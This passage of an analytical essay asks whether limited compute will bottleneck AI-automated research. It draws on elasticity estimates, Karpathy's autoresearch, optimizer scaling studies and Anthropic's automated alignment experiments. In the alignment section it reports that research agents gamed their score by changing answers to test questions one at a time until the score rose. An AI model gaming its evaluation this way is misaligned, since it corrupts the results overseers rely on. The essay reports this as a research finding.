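If ρ is below −1, the ceiling is lower than Amdahl's law would give, and it approaches 1, or no gain, as ρ becomes more negative. The uranium bomb was close to this extreme, because its design could have taken longer without delaying the bomb. An AI company would be in the same position if its chips were always busy and its researchers already had good experiments waiting to be run.

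The two formulas also need different evidence. A manager can estimate p from a record of how long each part of a project took. Estimating ρ requires observing how research output changes as labor and compute change, and research output is hard to measure.

### What to look for

If experiment compute is the slow step, AI agents will write experiments faster than the available chips can run them, and queues for chips will grow. Researchers who need more resources will mostly ask for compute, whereas the codebreakers who wrote to Churchill asked for clerks and typists.

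Queues alone are poor evidence, though. If a company lets its researchers use chips without charging their budgets, a queue will probably form even when many of the waiting experiments are hardly worth running. What the company gives up to get more experiment compute, such as new hires or chips that could be serving customers, would be more informative.

The pace of research progress should also depend more on compute than on labor, and increasingly so as the number of AI agents grows. At ρ = −0.4 with 1,000 times today's labor, 1% more compute would raise the pace by 0.94%, while 1% more labor would raise it by 0.06%. In the Cobb–Douglas case, each would still raise it by 0.5%.

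Spending may also show whether σ is above or below 1. As AI makes research labor cheaper, compute's share of research spending should rise if σ is below 1 and fall if σ is above 1, because in the second case companies would replace experiments with the cheaper labor. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how companies divide research spending among staff, AI agents, compute and other categories. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their spending on experiment compute by research area and over time. They found no public data on how much inference compute companies use for research, so outsiders can't yet tell how much automated research labor costs.

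Lambert proposed a different sign in Interconnects in 2025, a fall in research's share of compute relative to inference. He reasoned that if a little more research compute could bring extremely rapid progress, companies would make serving customers a much lower priority. But this mainly tests whether research pays better than serving customers. If labor is abundant and chips are scarce, an extra chip for experiments is especially valuable, so a compute bottleneck could lead a company to move chips toward research.

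Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe found it hard to interpret the absence of a bottleneck, because the bottleneck might not exist or might not matter yet. The second possibility is hard to rule out because, under the CES function, a tenfold increase in labor produces similar results across most of the table. A company would learn much more if its research labor grew a thousandfold while its chips stayed the same, since the pace of progress would then be about 5 times today's at ρ = −0.4 but 32 times today's at ρ = 0.

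## The case that AI experiments are unlike plants, flights and trials

People who doubt that compute will hold back automated research often start by rejecting the comparison with earlier crash programs. Oak Ridge took months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and CORONA's engineers waited weeks between launches. An AI agent can change a small model, train it, check the result and start again in about six minutes.

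In the table below, the plant figures are for Oak Ridge, the flight figures are for CORONA and the trial figures are for Moderna. The last column describes a test by SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers. The company gave an AI agent 16 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations, for eight hours. The flight and trial costs are rough orders of magnitude.

| | Uranium plants | Test flight | Phase 3 trial | Small AI experiment |
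|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,188 million to the end of 1945 | Millions of dollars | Hundreds of millions of dollars | About 30 cents |
| Duration | 29 months from groundbreaking to one bomb's worth | 41 days between launches, on average | 112 days to the first result | About 6 minutes |
| Repeatability | Another bomb's worth took about 8 weeks by late 1945 | Needs a new rocket and satellite | Needs new volunteers and enough infections | The same code can run again immediately |
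| What it uses up | Uranium, electricity and labor | The rocket and usually the satellite | Volunteers who have not had the disease or a vaccine | A few minutes of one chip's time |
| How many at once | Three plants, working as a chain by 1945 | One | One for each group of about 30,000 volunteers | 16, one per chip |
| What one result reveals | Whether the process works, and how fast | Usually the first serious fault | Whether one vaccine works | Whether one change helps a small model |

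Suppose a project has five faults, each hiding the next. The formula for masked faults gives 246 days to get past all five at CORONA's average pace, but only 36 minutes at six minutes per run. A failed AI run is also easier to understand than a failed satellite, because it leaves a detailed log and a researcher can rerun the same code with one line changed.

But researchers also learn much less from each result. Moderna's trial settled whether its vaccine worked. A six-minute experiment usually shows only that a small change made a small model very slightly better or worse, so researchers need to run a great many experiments.

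### Autoresearch

The best-known system for running such experiments is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a short program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI. An AI agent edits a single file that defines a small language model and how to train it. The agent then trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU and measures how well the model predicts text outside its training data. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries something else. Karpathy tested the program on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and expected about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

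The fixed time limit makes very different changes comparable. A bigger model gets through fewer training steps in five minutes, so it does better only if the extra size makes up for the lost training. The drawback is that the best design depends on which chip is used.

Karpathy also let an agent work for two days on his own small language model. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) adds that the agent found them on a 12-layer model, and that they reduced the training time of a 24-layer model from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent averaged about 15 experiments an hour, slightly more than the published program allows, so its setup probably differed from the published one. Karpathy expects all the leading companies to do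 this kind of research, although their training code is far longer than his 630 lines.

Some critics told Karpathy that companies had automated similar searches for years under the name AutoML. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. AutoML systems mostly rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms to decide what to try. An agent that can work out why a change failed should need fewer attempts.

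On one GPU, autoresearch is still a slow serial process. In SkyPilot's test, each experiment took about five minutes of training and one minute of setup and thinking. By Amdahl's law, eliminating the setup and thinking time would make the process only 1.2 times as fast. Adding GPUs helped much more. With 16 of them, the agent ran about 90 experiments an hour instead of 10 and reached its best result in about 8 hours. SkyPilot estimated from a simulation that one GPU would have needed 72 hours.

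The extra chips also changed how the agent searched. It tried six different widths for the model at once, for example, and saw the trend after five minutes instead of half an hour. But the gains soon shrank:

| Experiments | What the agent was mainly changing | Improvement in score | Improvement per 100 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | Basic training settings | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 200 to 420 | Width of the model | 0.004 | 0.002 |
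| 420 to 560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 560 to 700 | The rule for adjusting parameters | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| 700 to 910 | Combinations of the remaining settings | Almost none | Almost none |

This is the skeptics' argument on a very small scale. Ideas still got harder to find even though experiments were cheap, and the agent got three-quarters of its total improvement from the first 200 experiments. SkyPilot concluded that further gains would need new ideas about the model's design or longer training runs. Better thinking could produce the design ideas, but longer runs take more compute.

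Agents can keep improving their results for longer on some problems. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by 18 AI models to train a small language model in fewer steps, each using eight H200 chips. According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 3,010 steps after a day and 2,726 after 8.7 days. At SkyPilot's estimate of $2.30 an hour per H200, eight chips would cost about $3,800 for those 8.7 days. In an earlier test, in May 2026, Prime Intellect's agents beat the human record after about 10,000 runs in two weeks, but they struggled to come up with new ideas on their own.

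METR warned in July 2026 that reports of this kind are biased toward successes, and that it is hard to judge how much the agents contribute relative to human effort.

### Agents doing alignment research

Researchers at Anthropic have used the same approach for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The researchers chose this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

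The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

score = (strong model's result − weak teacher's result) / (result with correct answers − weak teacher's result)

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chat replies people prefer, and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per hour of agent work. The models were so small that each training run took less than two hours.

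When all the agents started with the same instructions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas, as Lambert would have predicted. Giving each agent a different, loosely worded direction prevented this and raised the final score.

The methods did not always work in other settings. The best one also helped with math and coding, but another failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways the team had not predicted. Some found the correct answers by changing their answer to one test question at a time and checking whether the score rose.

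In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and stricter rules. Groups of five agents each worked on one kind of bad behavior in a small model, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200, and another AI model checked the code for cheating before training began. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across ten kinds of behavior. The best closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score and still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

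At SkyPilot's estimated price, 1,601 half-hour runs would cost about $1,800 in chip time, not counting the tests afterward. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour, while Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven kinds of behavior that the humans worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents typically tried more than 150 methods. Being able to try again easily is the advantage people claim for AI research. The size of the agents' lead also depends on the measure. On deception, Anthropic reports that human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents' best methods closed 85%, but the best agent method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

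All of these problems had a score that a computer could calculate quickly. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that much alignment work is hard to supervise, so automated research could produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong. More chips would do little to solve that problem.

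### Davidson's replies to the skeptics

The agents' results show that many useful AI experiments need little compute, but the skeptics could accept that and still think the important ones need a lot. Davidson's research note for Forethought then gives his reasons for doubting the skeptics' argument.

One is that better algorithms make experiments cheaper. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy calculated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train its language model GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 chips for a week. By January 2026 he could train a model with a higher test score for about $73, so the 2019 budget would pay for almost 600 such runs. Some of that saving came from better and cheaper chips, however, and an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware could use only the part that came from better algorithms.

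Davidson has two responses to the skeptics' answer that only near-frontier experiments count. First, researchers may be able to learn enough from experiments that use a smaller and smaller share of a company's chips. Second, if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips and the number of such experiments that anyone could run fell. The second argument is good but not conclusive, because the number of AI researchers grew over the same period and may have made up for the lost experiments.

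Davidson also expects smarter researchers to get more out of each experiment by picking better ideas, designing smaller tests and stopping a run as soon as it is clearly failing. The Anthropic studies give some support to this. Wen and colleagues found that agents did better without a fixed procedure, because they then ran quick, small tests of an idea before starting full training. Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published research that their agents normally read. The best method then closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, although each method had the same training budget. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be partly luck.

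Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher, instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. At ρ = −0.4, the manufacturing estimate, no number of researchers, however good, could speed up progress by more than about six times. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because companies already employ some of their best researchers. Still, if the survey is right, compute is probably less of a bottleneck in AI research than the manufacturing estimate implies.

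Davidson has other reasons not to rely on estimates of ρ from the wider economy, which he had heard ranged from about −1.2 to −0.15. These estimates measure the effect of adding more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. Most also cover short periods, and longer-run estimates tend to be closer to 0. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms with a sudden influx of workers first run short of equipment, then adapt their production to the new mix of workers and machines. Davidson thinks AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks instead of years.

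His last argument is that progress may need only one route that avoids heavy compute. Researchers could try to extrapolate from small experiments, design much better experiments, write better software around existing models or use those models to improve the training data. These routes challenge the CES function's assumption that research cannot do without compute. Davidson expects companies to switch to whichever route works best with abundant labor. Groves hedged similarly by building more than one kind of plant. A skeptic could reply that every promising result may eventually need a test on a large model, whichever route produced it.

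Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He bases this largely on his judgment of how fast progress could possibly go with today's chips. He finds a limit below 10 times the current pace implausible, and a limit below 30 times somewhat implausible, which rules out values of ρ much below −0.2. He admits that a skeptic could accept a lower limit.

He also writes that the choice of ρ within his range matters little until research labor has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high. With equal weights, the pace at ρ = 0 is already about three times the pace at ρ = −0.2 when labor has grown 1,000-fold, and about 16 times when it has grown 100,000-fold.

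Davidson very tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. (Effective compute accounts for better algorithms, so halving the calculations needed to train a model doubles effective compute.) Someone could think an explosion this large is unlikely and still expect extremely fast progress. Davidson was not sure that he and Epoch AI really disagreed about the outcome. His range also overlaps with the 10% to 20% that Erdil gave in 2026, although Erdil's figure covered only the next three years.

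### Slow corporations

The slow-corporations argument, from 2025, relies on a thought experiment about three imaginary AI companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading company | Typical of a leading company that has hired quickly | As good as the world's best 100 |
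| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, which gives them 50 years of working time in one calendar year. At SlowCorp, another hypothetical company, researchers think at one-fiftieth of human speed.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, perhaps a tenth as much or less. Supporters of the argument ask why, if taking away researchers' time, colleagues and skills does so much harm, adding much more of each would not help a great deal. The gain would be small only if today's balance between labor and compute happened to be special. Supporters guess that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

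The most convincing reply is that AI companies have adapted to the staff and chips they have. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and one week to use them, which is not enough time to finish a normal large training run. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated more of its experiments and designed training runs that finished in a day. It would probably still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much. Some of SlowCorp's trouble therefore comes from the sudden change and is weak evidence about the value of labor.

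Another weakness is that expecting SlowCorp to do very badly is not a reason to expect AutomatedCorp to do very well. Ignoring differences in quality, SlowCorp has about 1/250 of NormalCorp's labor and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times more labor than NormalCorp. In the Cobb–Douglas case of the CES function, SlowCorp would be 16 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp 50 times faster. At ρ = −0.4, SlowCorp would be almost 60 times slower, but AutomatedCorp would be only 5 times faster.

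Supporters could object that this calculation assumes labor and compute are in balance today. Researchers who thought 50 times more slowly than people and made the same assumption would wrongly conclude that thinking at human speed would gain them little. Research compute has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012, so it would be a coincidence if today's ratio of labor to compute happened to be the balanced one. But it may not be entirely a coincidence, because companies can shift money between salaries and chips whenever one becomes much more useful than the other.

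### AI work that is still slow or expensive

Training a leading model costs far more than a six-minute, 30-cent experiment. GPT-2 was one of the most advanced language models of 2019, and training it cost about $43,000. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs across several models in 2024, enough to pay for about 1.6 billion such experiments. Building the newest models has probably become more than a thousand times more expensive since 2019, even though matching GPT-2 has become almost 600 times cheaper.

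A company can afford very few runs of that size, so it tests what it can beforehand, as NASA did with the Saturn V. But unlike a rocket, which can't be reused after launch, a model can be copied during training and the copies used for later experiments. Chen and colleagues, for example, had Claude Sonnet 5 try more than 50 ways of improving the behavior of an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 Anthropic released. Some experiments on a leading model are therefore quite fast once a company has paid to train it.

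Other work is slow because problems take a long time to appear. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will show up only when agents work for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If a company wants to be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one task in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 tasks without that failure. If each task takes two days, 10,000 agents working at once would finish in six days. This is much faster than a vaccine trial, but the company would have to pay for the inference compute and repeat the test after every important change to the model.

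Agents cannot replace people in all of these tests. Chen and colleagues note that their measures are only proxies for how a model behaves in actual use, and that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them. A company may discover these failures only after many people have used the model. To learn whether students who rely on an AI tutor for a year get worse at working alone, it has to wait a year, however many chips it owns. Research can continue during that year unless the company needs the answer before it can build the next model.

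## Whether researchers and small experiments can stand in for large ones

A six-minute training run is useful to an AI company only if its result also holds for the far larger models the company sells. If small runs predict large ones poorly, the company still needs a few enormous tests, much as rocket programs need flights and vaccine programs need trials. The comparison fails if researchers can learn most of what they need from small runs. Economists have studied this question through what AI companies buy, and computer scientists have studied it by training the same designs at several sizes.

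### One dataset and two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from AI companies themselves instead of borrowing a figure from manufacturing. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and their main regressions use 27 company-years. (The years they list for each company add up to 25.) Their method relies on the fact that a company buying two inputs changes the mix when relative prices change. If it buys its research as cheaply as it can, the CES function implies

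ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is experiment compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. AI systems did little research before 2025, so H includes only people.

Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. The regression gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. At that value, halving the price of compute leads a company to buy six times as much of it per employee. Labor and compute would be strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of compute would not put a ceiling on research.

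Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Experiments may have to grow along with the largest training runs, so they replaced compute with near-frontier experiments. With T for training compute, the equation becomes

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, the inputs are perfect complements, so extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

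An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, experiment compute per employee rises sixfold, and the largest training run grows tenfold. If the input is compute, σ is ln 6 / ln 2, or 2.58. If the input is near-frontier experiments, each one needs ten times the compute at half the price, so it costs five times as much. The company can run only 0.6 times as many per employee, so σ is ln 0.6 / ln 0.2, or 0.32.

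The company triples its spending per employee on experiments in both cases. If experiments have become cheaper, the increase suggests that they are replacing something else, but if they have become more expensive, it suggests that the company can't do without them.

Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the second version. If compute alone were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, but it changed σ a great deal. However, their data on experiment compute are too weak for this test. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed, because they are in effect assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant.

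The algebra shows how much this matters. If K is always a third of T, training compute appears on both sides of the second equation, which reduces to

ln H = σ ln T − σ ln(w/r) + constant

The estimate of σ then depends on whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when people were relatively expensive. They did not, so σ came out near zero. But companies hiring as fast as they could would produce the same result whatever the true σ was. Adding training compute would probably have changed the first estimate anyway, because Whitfill and Wu had used training compute to calculate K.

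The other data are patchy too. The most reliable wage figures come from financial statements, which cover DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI only from 2016 to 2018. The rest come from job postings, salary websites and news reports. The staff counts include people who do no research. When a company released no major model in a year, Whitfill and Wu reused its training compute from the year before.

They reran both regressions in several ways:

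| Version | σ with compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1. This matters less in practice than it might seem, because with equal weights 0.89 implies a ceiling of more than 300 times today's pace. The second column is less precise than it looks. Once errors in the data are taken into account, the margin of error on its main estimate just includes the manufacturing figure of 0.7.

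Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes both Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran many simulations with different assumptions, and a software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of them. Tadepalli cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiment compute is a strong complement to labor but leaves that bottleneck out of the model, so the 49% figure is too high if the bottleneck is real.

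### Counting near-frontier experiments

Whitfill and Wu calculate the number of near-frontier experiments as E = x × (experiment compute / training compute). The result depends mostly on x, which is 1 if only full-size runs are informative and 1,000 if runs a thousandth of that size are just as informative.

| | Experiment compute is a third of training compute | Experiment compute is nine times training compute |
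|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.33 experiments | 9 experiments |
| x = 1,000 | 333 experiments | 9,000 experiments |

The first column uses Whitfill and Wu's ratio. The second follows Cunningham and colleagues, who count all of OpenAI's R&D compute outside final training runs as experiments, which was about 90% of the total in 2024. The two sources evidently separate training from experiments differently, and this difference changes E by a factor of 27. Changing x from 1 to 1,000 changes E by a factor of 1,000.

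A constant x has no effect on the estimate of σ. But if AI researchers become better at extrapolating from small runs, x will rise, and the company will be able to run more useful experiments without buying more chips. The company could also stop making its largest model more capable. Training a model of the same ability would then take less compute as algorithms improved, which would also raise E.

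Writing for Forethought, Davidson argued that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer while algorithms kept improving. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite support the claim about scarcity. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of near-frontier experiments the world's chips can run falls by 18% to 34% a year.

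Davidson's objection is stronger against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, which puts σ close to zero, than against the milder claim that σ is about 0.7. If σ is zero, no number of researchers can make up for lost experiments, so people who think it is close to zero can't reply that a growing research staff did so.

The worldwide count may also be the wrong one to use. If the leading companies hold a growing share of the chips, they may be able to run about as many near-frontier experiments as before. Whitfill and Wu assume a constant ratio, so their data cannot show whether this happened.

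The most serious reply is that steady progress does not prove researchers kept making discoveries at a steady rate. If an old discovery saves more compute as training runs get bigger, measured progress can continue for years after the discovery.

### Gains that grow with scale

There is some evidence that this happened. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. It left out improvements whose benefit changes with scale, because its statistical fits suggested that they were negligible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the same gain by experiment and concluded that most of it appears only at large scale.

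They first trained small models with and without the main improvements of the period. Together, the changes they tested raised efficiency by less than a factor of ten. With published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could account for less than a factor of 100 at small scale. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design.

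Gundlach and colleagues then compared two language model designs at several sizes. The LSTM was the usual design before 2017, and the Transformer replaced it. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trends to the training runs of 2023 gave a factor of about 350.

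The reason is that loss falls roughly as a power of compute. If the exponent is a for the old design and b for the new one, the saving from switching is proportional to

C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the compute that the old design would use. If the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If a/b is 0.8, it grows by a factor of 1.58 with every tenfold increase in compute. A change that saves a factor of 1.5 in a small test would then save a factor of 24 with a million times the compute. A change that doubles the cost of the small test would break even at 32 times the compute, but a researcher who saw only the small test would probably have thrown it away.

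The other gain that grew with scale came from better dividing compute between model size and training data. Companies had relied on a 2020 rule that favored model size too heavily, and researchers corrected it in 2022. The correction barely reduced the compute needed at the scale of the original experiments, but reduced it by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the Transformer and the corrected rule.

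Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute could slow the discovery of new algorithms as well as their use, since an important idea may look unremarkable in a small test. Their work is good evidence for the skeptics. It also weakens Davidson's argument based on the past decade, because part of the measured progress may have come from using the Transformer in ever larger runs.

But the Transformer's steeper improvement was already visible in these experiments, whose largest model had only 29 million parameters. A researcher can estimate a design's trend by training it at several small sizes, though not from a single small run. The Transformer was also ahead in the small tests, so even without the trend, a researcher would have picked the better design, but would have greatly underestimated its advantage at larger sizes. However, the extrapolation to 2023 is long, and small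 errors in the exponents would change the estimated savings considerably.

The rule from 2020 shows how such extrapolations can go wrong. Later researchers blamed the error on the small size of the models, parameters the original team had left out of its count, and a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of each run. Only the first reflects a shortage of compute, since more careful work on small models could have avoided the other two.

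Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favored large models. They cite estimates that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate the possible consequence with an extreme formula:

ability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until the company gets more compute.

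They also suggest a less discouraging explanation, which is that companies expected to have more compute every year and so looked for algorithms that would work well in larger runs. A company with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that made better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. We can't tell from the past record how many such algorithms exist, because the richest companies have had little reason to look for them.

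### The compute behind past innovations

Useful ideas have often come from small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett who argued with Davidson.) For each one, he estimated how much compute its inventors used in their published experiments.

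About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, about 1/300 of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues use as their 2023 level, where the Transformer had a large advantage.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that it still learned. Some of them needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method of spreading a model over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

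The compute used for each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. The compute used for the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, so the typical experiment behind an innovation shrank by roughly 40% to 50% a year relative to those runs. That supports Davidson's claim that researchers can learn from experiments that use a shrinking share of a company's chips. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, x seems to have been rising.

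Barnett's method leaves out a lot of compute, though. He counted only experiments that appeared in the papers introducing successful ideas, which excludes failed attempts and most of the later work to check that an idea still helped in a larger model. He notes that this later work may often take much more compute than the original research. A company deciding whether to put an untested idea into a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars would want those checks. He also left out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which may have needed larger experiments.

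His figures therefore show that researchers can often come up with a good idea and find the first evidence for it with little compute, but not how much compute a company needs to pick the best of a hundred promising ideas.

### Predicting a large run

Optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training, are a good test of whether researchers can make that choice using small runs. Most companies have used AdamW, and inventors of alternatives have often claimed that theirs train models up to twice as fast.

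In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford compared the optimizer AdamW with ten alternatives on models of four sizes. (This is not the group that ran Anthropic's agent study.) The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Many claims of larger speedups came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one standard recipe, changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, made AdamW twice as fast.

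Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that small experiments seemed misleading here because of poorly chosen settings. The best learning rate for a small model may be wrong for a large one, and searching for a new one at full size usually takes too much compute. Qiu and colleagues derived how the learning rate should change with a model's width and depth, and used a similar rule for a second setting. With these rules, three alternative optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW as models grew from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared with the wrong rules.

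Their explanation of why tuning matters so much also applies to other small improvements. In language models, loss may fall only as compute to the power 0.05, so

change in compute ≈ change in loss / 0.05

A 2% difference in loss then equals about a 40% difference in compute, so an optimizer that is really 1.4 times as fast as AdamW can look no better if poor settings raise its loss by 2%.

Better theory replaced some large experiments here, because researchers no longer had to search for good settings at every size. Whether it can do so for bigger models is still unclear. The largest model in Qiu and colleagues' tests had 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of leading companies. Wen and colleagues got their figure of 1.1 using eight times the usual amount of data for a model of that size, which may explain some of the disagreement.

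Other comparisons have found that the ranking of optimizers changes as models get larger. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Lion and Signum did poorly on a model with 720 million parameters, while MARS rose to second place. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) proposes a formula in which every optimizer has the same exponents and differs only in how efficiently it uses parameters and data. If the formula is right, small runs should be quite informative about large ones. But the researchers adopted shared exponents partly because fitting separate ones gave unreliable results, so the formula assumes much of what a company would want to know.

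Even a modest increase in model size can reverse a result. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how many times a model should train on the same text when text is scarce. A model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions of a Wikipedia dataset than with 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions were clearly better. Measuring the smaller model more precisely would not have revealed the reversal. The larger model still took very little compute to train, so a researcher who suspected a problem could easily have checked.

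*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared eight methods of improving a model after its main training, in about 240 runs on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their ranking changed with model size, task and even the way of scoring the answers. But variants of the same basic formula differed by only about one percentage point, compared with about 10 points between broader types of training and 50 between model sizes. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal methods does little harm. Such mistakes matter more if AI agents find hundreds of tiny improvements and the company has to know which of them will add up in a large model.

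AI systems may also save compute by predicting how a run will end. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) showed language models the first 20% of two training runs and asked which would finish with the lower loss. The hardest pairs included some that differed in their cooldown, the period near the end when the learning rate falls. Wen and colleagues had found that the order of two optimizers can flip during this period, so the run that is ahead early may not win. Given the settings and a description of each run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 picked the winner in 14 of 17 cooldown pairs. When the researchers instead picked winners by comparing the model's separate forecasts for the two runs, they were right on only 8.

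Seventeen pairs are far too few to establish that such predictions are reliable. If they were, a company could start five runs with the compute needed to finish one. Predicting the end of a run from its beginning is also a different problem from predicting a large model's results from a small one's.

Small experiments therefore seem good for eliminating bad ideas, and fairly good for measuring improvements when researchers know how the settings should change with size. They are worst for judging ideas whose benefit grows with scale, and those ideas may be the most valuable. x probably varies a lot from one idea to another, so a single number for all AI research may be misleading.

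### Experiments on substitution

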